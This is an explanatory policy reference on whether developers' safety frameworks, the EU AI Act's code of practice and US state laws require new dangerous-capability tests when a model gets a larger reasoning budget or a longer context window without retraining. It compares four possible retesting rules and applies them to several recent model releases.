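The advertised window is the most text a model will accept, but the model may only work well with much less. Grok 4 Fast accepted two million tokens, but its performance dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000. Newer models do better, at least at finding information. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2, a long-context test, with a million tokens. In December 2026, Subquadratic, a company that specialises in long inputs, released a model with a four-million-token window. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports scores of 92.6% at full length on RULER, which the company uses to measure retrieval, and 68% on LongBench v2, which it presents as a test of reasoning across documents.

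How much of a long context window a model can use depends on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The leading models did well on several tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. A model might find one password in a million tokens of stolen files but be unable to plan an attack that depends on hundreds of details scattered through them.

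A rule that required new tests whenever the context window passed a certain size would often flag the wrong models. In 2025, Meta advertised a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, ten times the size of Opus 4.6's window a year later. The rule would also not cover an update that trained a model to use its existing window better, which may have been the more important part of Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.

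The rule would also have to specify which window size counts, the default or the maximum. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the default window of GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens in its Codex and Work products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026), a Chinese news report. Users could still set the window themselves, up to one million tokens. The new default made most users' agents compact their records less often, but an attacker who had already chosen the maximum gained nothing from it.

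Refusal tests should cover inputs up to the advertised maximum context length, because a user can send a million tokens whether or not the model uses them well. To test for dangerous abilities, the developer has to measure how long an input can get before the model can no longer do the relevant tasks.

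## What developers' frameworks and laws count as a change

Developers seldom mention reasoning budgets or context windows when they define which changes require new safety tests. Most of their rules use broader phrases, such as a "substantial modification" or a "material" increase in capability, and leave the developer to decide whether a top reasoning tier qualifies. Other rules tie the requirement to a training run, so they don't cover a product that runs on existing weights. The European Union's code of practice is the main exception, because it mentions inference compute.

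### Google's two conditions

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google said it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Adding a top reasoning-effort tier without changing the model's weights does not count toward either threshold.

Under version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google commits to a full test against its thresholds before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another full test only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The framework sets no fixed interval between tests.

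The second condition narrowed the trigger. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, Google committed to a further assessment whenever a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google said the rule was there because such changes might affect its earlier reasoning, but it did not make that effect a separate condition.

There is a good argument for the change. Google accepts the risks of a model that has reached none of Google's capability levels because the model lacks the abilities that severe harm would require. A gain in capability weakens that justification only if the model was already close to a level. However, Google has to estimate how close the improved model is to a level before deciding whether to measure this properly.

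The timing of the check is a bigger problem for top tiers. Google typically looks for material increases when it finishes a post-training run, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. It considers the model's origin, size and performance on general benchmarks, and may add a light version of its dangerous-capability tests. The extra training for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would prompt such a check, but a mode that only ran more lines of reasoning in parallel would not, unless someone at Google asked for one. Similarly, a longer context window would prompt a check if Google trained the model to use it, but not if Google only changed the serving system.

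Google also treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It promises to do additional testing on new versions but does not say whether a reasoning setting counts as a version.

Version 3.1 offers better protection at the first assessment. Google had already promised to test models with suitable scaffolding "and other augmentations", and it has now added inference compute to that commitment in order to assess the systems people will probably build with the model. If the first assessment includes an inference budget as large as the later top tier's, releasing that tier adds little that Google has not already measured. Google may also consider possible "capability improvements after the risk assessment" when it judges how much risk remains after its safeguards.

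One of Google's thresholds covers whatever reasoning budget its researchers used, because it depends on the effect a model has already had. A model reaches the first level for accelerating AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result.

### How the safety buffer works

The safety buffer is the gap between an alert threshold and the Critical Capability Level above it. It has to be wide enough to cover the progress that a model's successors make before Google tests again.

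Suppose a single test score could represent a model's ability. If scores rise by g points a month and Google tests every T months, the buffer between the alert threshold and the Critical level must be at least g × T points. For example, suppose the alert threshold is 40, the Critical level is 60, scores rise three points a month and tests are six months apart. Scores would rise 18 points between tests, which is within the 20-point buffer. A model that scored 39 would have a successor at about 57 by the next test, still below the Critical level.

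If Google adds a top tier that scores 12 points higher on the same weights, the score rises from 39 to 51 on the day of release. That leaves a buffer of nine points, or three months of progress. By the next test the score would be 69, exceeding the original buffer, which was large enough for gradual improvement alone.

Google can avoid this by testing at the top tier's budget from the start, since the score of 51 would then have crossed the alert threshold immediately. It can also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer too small. Outsiders can't check the calculation, because Google's definition of an alert threshold refers to the next assessment "cycle" and version 3.1 does not say how long that cycle is.

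Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. In the example, raising the threshold from 40 to 50 would halve the buffer below the Critical level. A model at 49 would then pass the Critical level when Google added the 12-point top tier.

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added tracked capability levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google updated for the new version, presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A modest gain from extra compute could cross one of these lower levels while the Critical level is still far off. Google uses early-warning tests for both kinds of level but defines alert thresholds only for the Critical ones, so a model may reach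 a tracked level without setting off an earlier alert.

### What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI's trigger is better suited to top tiers because it applies to deployments as well as to models. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI covers "any new or updated deployment" with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on its safeguards already addresses the risks. The examples fall into four groups:

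- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially advance what AI systems can do, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use
- significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they make its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A top tier on unchanged weights could belong to the third group, for which OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding "significant new features". The tier could count as a significant new feature, and so could a much longer context window, although OpenAI mentions neither.

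OpenAI's framework exempts risks that the company has already addressed, so the top reasoning-effort tier of a model with High safeguards is covered only if it might plausibly reach Critical. This is reasonable if the safeguards work as well at the top tier as at the lower one, but if they do not, the safeguards report may no longer apply.

The condition "unexpectedly significant" is hard to apply without a test, because a developer has to measure the top tier at least roughly to compare its gain with what it expected. Judging whether there is a "plausible chance" also requires a forecast, which OpenAI could base on the standard tier's scores and the gains from earlier top tiers. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish that forecast, and OpenAI published no separate test results for o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

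OpenAI recognised in the same framework that reasoning advances "can unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. These would suit top tiers, since every deployment the framework covers goes through the automated tests, while slower studies with human experts are reserved for cases that need more evidence. But OpenAI runs the automated tests on a top tier only after it decides that the framework covers that tier.

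The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes that decision in unclear cases. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's commitment to test at the highest tier of system settings should make some of these decisions unnecessary, though it works less well when a tier arrives after launch, as o3-pro did eight weeks later.

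The wording of OpenAI's framework may soon change. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI set out further controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

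Before external release, OpenAI runs more safety and alignment tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card. Outside groups also test the most capable models. OpenAI reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

These reviews make it harder for a new model to reach customers without a decision by someone responsible for safety. They are less effective for a new tier of a model already on sale, because the model has passed its last review and does not change stage when OpenAI gives it a larger reasoning budget. OpenAI could still review the tier under the Preparedness Framework, but the stage rule alone would not require it. The same is true of a longer context window.

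Yet one of OpenAI's three reasons for strict controls during research is that researchers sometimes use larger set-ups than the public gets, 日本時事新聞 reports. The example was the 10,000 agents that OpenAI assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If 10,000 agents need stronger containment than one agent with the same weights, a commercial product that uses many more agents than before deserves a review too.

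OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would cover a top tier that needed a new run of this kind, but not one that only spent more compute on answers, because there would be no training run to document.

### Anthropic's move away from effective compute

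Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The three-month limit was partly meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more useful without a new large training run. Under that limit, a top reasoning-effort tier would also have been tested in the next round, although possibly after release.

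In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these rules with a test of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met the test if its results on automated tests in risky domains improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

Because the newer rule used test results, a top tier could in principle qualify without any additional training. Suppose scores on a hacking test rise by five points for each doubling of effective compute, so that the fourfold threshold equals a 10-point gain. If extra reasoning raised the same model's score by 12 points, that would be equivalent to a 5.3-fold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic would have had to reassess the model. But the gain would not have appeared if Anthropic ran the automated tests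 only at the standard setting.

The rule could have treated a longer context window in the same way, but automated tests with short inputs would show no gain from it. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4's longer window would have needed a full assessment only if it produced a large gain on the relevant tests or if six months of improvements had built up.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on regular reporting and commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the new model affects the analysis. A new top tier or a longer window that falls short of that standard can wait for the next regular report, by which time customers may have used it for months.

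### Inference compute in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has it. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

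Under the code, developers keep a model report in which they explain to the Commission's AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They have to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples of how a model's capabilities can change materially include an increase in inference compute, further post-training and access to more tools. The code also lists inference compute as a possible trigger point for lighter tests during a model's life.

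This rule is stronger than a general promise to reassess because it requires developers to act before release. A developer that deliberately makes a change requiring an update must finish the new risk assessment and the report before putting the changed model on the market. A top tier on unchanged weights would therefore need a full assessment before release if the extra compute undermined the reasoning in the earlier assessment. The same general test would apply to a longer context window.

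The developer still makes the first judgement, and can conclude that a top tier's gain is too small to matter or that the original tests already used as much compute. The AI Office can ask for information and evaluate the model itself, so the developer's judgement is not necessarily final, whereas it is final under the developer's own framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, gives three examples of when it might update a model report: a material change in capabilities through further post-training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. These are only examples, so a Pro tier could also prompt an update, but an employee who used the list as a checklist would find nothing about giving a model more inference compute for each answer.

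The legal framework dates from May 2026. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. However, the capability levels that lead to stronger safeguards are nearly the same in both frameworks, so the lower figures alone do not make a top tier more likely to need new tests.

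OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. This check may rarely affect top tiers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and at that pace a model stops being the company's most capable before six months have passed.

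The framework is more useful on the original decision to accept a model's risks. OpenAI records its reasons for that decision and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A larger reasoning budget is easy to foresee. For example, OpenAI could record that its conclusion from a hacking test assumes at most 50 million tokens per attempt, so that staff would know to review the risks again for a product with a higher limit.

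### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

A company that ran an existing model 100 times and selected the best answer would use none of that allowance, because it would not train the model. Huang and Yang's procedure for olympiad problems would also count as zero, because it changed only how they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extending the context window would count only for the training it involved, which would probably be far below a third.

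The guidelines treat the original developer's later work on the same large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new name or price therefore does not make a Pro version a new model. The developer remains responsible for it, and the code's rules on material changes determine whether it needs a new assessment.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the compute used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

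The law could therefore apply to a top tier or a longer context window, but each developer has considerable influence over whether it does. Google sets two conditions for a substantial modification, but whether they are met depends on Google's own view of the risk. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework California requires, but does not define a substantial modification in it. The rules on updating reports apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests after releasing an updated model or when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

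New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year. Like California's law, both rely on safety frameworks that large developers write and publish. Whether they cover a top tier or a longer window will probably depend, as in California, on how developers define a change. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could at least compare a developer's releases with the developer's own definition and ask why a Pro tier fell outside it.

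The rules give these results for a change that involves no new training:

| Rule | Larger reasoning budget | Longer context window | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework, version 3.1 | Covered if the gain threatens the case for accepting the risk, but nothing prompts a check | Same | Google |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered if it could plausibly reach a threshold not already addressed | Possibly, as a significant new feature | OpenAI |
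| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Not covered if the model is already on sale | Same | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Explanation at release if significantly more capable, otherwise the next regular report | Same | Anthropic |
| EU code of practice | Named as a possible material change | Covered only by the general test | The developer first, then the AI Office |
| Commission's one-third rule | Not covered | Not covered | Fixed by training compute |
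| California's SB 53 | Covered if "substantially modified" | Same | Mostly the developer |

### Why thresholds in training compute miss inference

Training compute is a convenient way to decide which models a law should cover. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it is a single number for the whole model, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But the number doesn't change after training ends, however the developer uses the model.

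The gap can be estimated from the rule of thumb that a language model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token. For a model with 200 billion active parameters that took 10^26 operations to train, each token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^15.

If a top tier runs 16 lines of reasoning with 50,000 tokens each, the answer takes 800,000 tokens and about 3.2 × 10^17 operations. That is 80 times as much compute as the ordinary answer, but only about three billionths of the training compute. Roughly 100 million such answers would equal a third of the training compute. Even then, the Commission's limit would not apply, because none of that computation would modify the model.

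Even a long hacking run uses less than a millionth of the training compute. An attempt with 100 million tokens, the limit AISI used on its simulated networks, takes about 4 × 10^19 operations at the same compute per token. Reading very long inputs takes more compute than the rough rule implies, but not a million times more.

Training-compute thresholds can also leave out a model entirely. A smaller model trained with fewer than 10^25 or 10^26 operations may match a larger one on some tasks if it gets enough attempts and a reliable way to check them. A law based only on training compute would cover the larger model but not the smaller one, even if both had the same success rate. Google's framework could address this, because the company may check for material gains in models that are not at the frontier.

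Lowering the training threshold would cover more small models but would not address changes in how developers run models. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a model trained with 10^26 would be covered from its first day, but the law would still need a separate rule for when the developer multiplied the model's reasoning budget by 80.

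## Four ways to write a rule for larger reasoning budgets

Terms like "substantial modification" leave developers to decide, release by release, whether a top tier needs new tests. Medical-device regulators in the United States faced a similar problem with software that manufacturers keep improving. They addressed it with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable.

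### A plan written before the change

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360e-4, a manufacturer does not need a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan to make, such as retraining a model on new patient data or supporting another make of scanner. The plan must also include a test protocol with acceptance criteria and an assessment of benefits and risks. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. If a modified device fails the criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new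 application before releasing it.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI more broadly. *Where Did the Update Go?* is about certifying that model updates stay within a declared "change envelope". *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses the FDA's plans alongside the EU AI Act and suggests that developers could adopt the Act's approach to system changes even where it does not bind them.

For reasoning budgets, a plan might look like this:

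| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Up to 16 parallel lines of reasoning with 50,000 tokens each, on the same weights |
| Test protocol | Automated biology and hacking tests at that budget, and refusal tests at the lowest and highest effort |
| Acceptance criteria | Every score at least five points below its alert threshold, and no significant drop in refusals of harmful requests |
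| Risk assessment | Whether usage limits and monitoring designed for the standard tier still work |
| Outside the plan | New training, larger budgets, new tools or a longer context window |

The analogy is imperfect because a model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low, and a careless test makes a low score more likely. A medical device has to perform well enough to pass, so its manufacturer has a reason to test it properly. The plan for a model would therefore have to specify the prompts, tools and number of attempts as well as the passing score. An outside reviewer would also have to approve the plan, as the FDA does for devices, so that the developer isn't approving its own.

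Even with a reviewer, the plan needs a rule for when a larger budget requires a full evaluation. There are at least four candidates.

### Retest only when the weights change

The least demanding rule lets a developer apply the standard tier's evaluation results to a top tier unless the model has been trained further. A tier on unchanged weights would need no new evaluation, and an auditor with access to training records could easily check compliance.

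The rule doesn't count any improvement that comes from using a model differently. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement made after initial training, including tools, prompting and choosing among several solutions. It uses published results rather than new experiments to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each, which is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. The estimated gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

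Since then, models have become better at using extra inference compute. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) attribute this to reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a Qwen model with about four billion parameters performed on a par with OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort after researchers had it combine and refine many of its own answers.

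The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to put inference and training compute on one scale. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he estimates that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

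By that rule, a tier with 16 lines of reasoning is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 16^0.7, or about seven. That exceeds the fourfold and sixfold increases at which Anthropic's and Google's first frameworks called for new tests, even though the model gets no additional training. Seven is an average, and some tasks benefit far more than others.

Ord also gives a good reason to keep a rule based on training. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a threshold that counted inference would depend on how each person used the model, which regulators would find much harder to apply. But this is mainly a problem for laws that decide which models to cover. A developer that sells a Pro tier has already set and priced the tier's reasoning budget, so it can test the tier without knowing what each customer will do.

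Most proposals for laws keep training compute as a measure and add something to it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view in the research literature is that training thresholds work as a first screen but are not enough on their own. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) favours a measure that includes inference compute. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but warns that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

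The problem is more serious for treaties that would cap training. The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines how inference scaling affects such limits. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained just below the cap and run with 1,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26 operations.

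### Test once at the highest budget

A developer could instead run one full evaluation at the largest budget it plans to sell and apply the results to every lower setting. Google came close to doing this with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The extra expense is modest for automated tests. Attempts in AISI's March study cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600, or about $57,000 at a tier that used 16 times as much compute. Studies with human experts don't need more experts at the higher setting, although each session may take longer.

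The rule does not cover a tier that the developer invents after launch, or users who build something stronger than the top tier. METR (2024) addressed this in its elicitation guidelines by aiming for a score that reflects what a model could do with plausible later improvements. By that standard, the highest budget on sale is too low for the evaluation if outsiders could easily exceed it.

Goemans and colleagues suggest basing the test on what an attacker with a given budget could get out of the model in a given time. Ord points out that an attacker may need only a few very good answers and could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on each. If an ordinary answer costs 10 cents, that would be $10,000 per answer. Many models would stop improving long before that point, so the developer should test whether theirs does.

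The highest setting is not always the most dangerous, as Deep Think's hacking results showed, so the rule can add a smaller set of tests at the standard setting. McFadyen and colleagues argue for measuring both ends of the compute range anyway, because the results show what a well-funded attacker could do with high compute and what everyone else could do with low compute.

### Retest near a threshold

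Under a margin rule, the developer tests a top tier only if the standard tier came within a stated distance of a capability or alert threshold. This focuses testing on the models where a small gain matters most. In a separate 2024 report, METR recommended a safety margin for improvements that the developer or outsiders might make after an evaluation. METR also ran preliminary experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agents to estimate how large those improvements could be.

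The difficulty is choosing the distance. Suppose the alert threshold is 40% and the top tier makes 16 independent attempts with a perfect selector. It reaches the threshold when

1 − (1 − p)^16 = 0.4,

which gives p ≈ 3.1%. A standard tier that scored 5% would look safely below the threshold, but the top tier could score up to 56%. Because tasks differ in difficulty, 3.1% is a cautious limit for independent attempts, though it makes no allowance for longer reasoning.

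This limit can also be far too cautious. GPT-5.5 scored 13.82% on OpenAI's DNA design test. The formula would allow that score to rise as high as 91%, above the 80% level for concern, so a margin based on the worst case would have required testing GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 16.5%.

A developer could set a more realistic margin for each domain from the gains it measured on earlier top tiers. But this assumes the next tier will behave like the last, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for inference compute, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between compute and performance, but they concede that forecasts are hard to rely on for safety decisions today. Eli and Joel warned that their earlier attempt, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, contained a lot of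 guesswork. Until forecasts improve, the margin should be wide, and developers should publish top-tier scores so that others can check it.

The rule also needs a baseline score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had no score from the expert exercise that led to Deep Think's CBRN warning.

### Retest after a jump

The remaining option is to run a few quick benchmarks on every new tier and do a full evaluation only if the scores rise by more than a set amount. This takes little time and works for any kind of change, including a longer context window.

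Developers already use versions of this rule. Google DeepMind tests its models at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, and OpenAI's 30-point limit on its biochemistry test works similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that reassesses its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. The reviewers wanted to know which tasks "performance" referred to. The sixfold threshold is also a problem if it refers to test scores, because a model that already scores above 17% cannot reach it.

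A jump limit has to be smaller than the gain that would cause concern, because random error will make a true ten-point gain measure less than ten points about half the time. The developer also needs to measure from a fixed starting point, or a series of small gains will never count as a jump. Under US medical device law, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one must use the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under a plan. An AI developer could likewise compare each tier with the last version that went through a full evaluation.

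General benchmarks can still miss dangerous gains, since gains in mathematics and in hacking do not always go together. The rule could instead take its quick tests from the risk domains and count single attempts. That would help more with hacking than with biology, where some of the most informative evidence comes from experts working with the model for hours.

### The rules applied to four releases

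The table below is this reference's own exercise. It sets both the margin and the jump at ten percentage points. A model also counts as within the margin if its developer said it was close to a threshold or had reached an alert threshold. For a model already at High, the margin applies to the Critical threshold.

| Release | Only when weights change | Highest budget on sale | Within the margin | After a jump | What the developer reported |
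|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | No new tests | Full tests | Biology tests | No new tests | No tests of o3-pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Full tests | Full tests | Hacking tests, CBRN unclear | Full tests | Full tests |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | No new tests | Full tests | None in biology, hacking unclear | No new tests | Selected tests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Full tests, at any setting | Full tests in Deep Think mode | Hacking tests, other domains unclear | Depends on the starting point | Full tests, mostly in Deep Think mode |

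The rules differ most clearly in the o3-pro row. Two of them would have let OpenAI skip new tests, because the weights were the same and the benchmark gains were small. The margin rule would have required tests only in biology, where o3 was close to the High threshold, and these would have taken much less work than a full evaluation.

Only the highest-budget rule would clearly have required more testing of GPT-5.5 Pro than OpenAI did. In biology, OpenAI's selected tests went beyond what the margin rule would have required, and they produced the measurements a developer would need to set a better margin next time.

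Both Gemini releases involved new training, so even the weakest rule would have required tests. But that rule does not specify which setting to test, so Google could have complied by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro only in its standard mode and then selling Deep Think without further tests. The jump rule is also unclear, because the size of the jump depends on which model is used as the baseline. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the February version of Deep Think scored 7.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's standard setting, but 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the last model with a full published evaluation.

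Goemans and colleagues mention the simpler policy of requiring an additional review whenever a developer deploys a model with extended reasoning. This would cover every row, but they do not specify what the review should include, and they warn that internal governance can become a formality. Publishing a change plan before the release would make that harder, because outsiders could compare the top tier's results with the criteria the developer had set.
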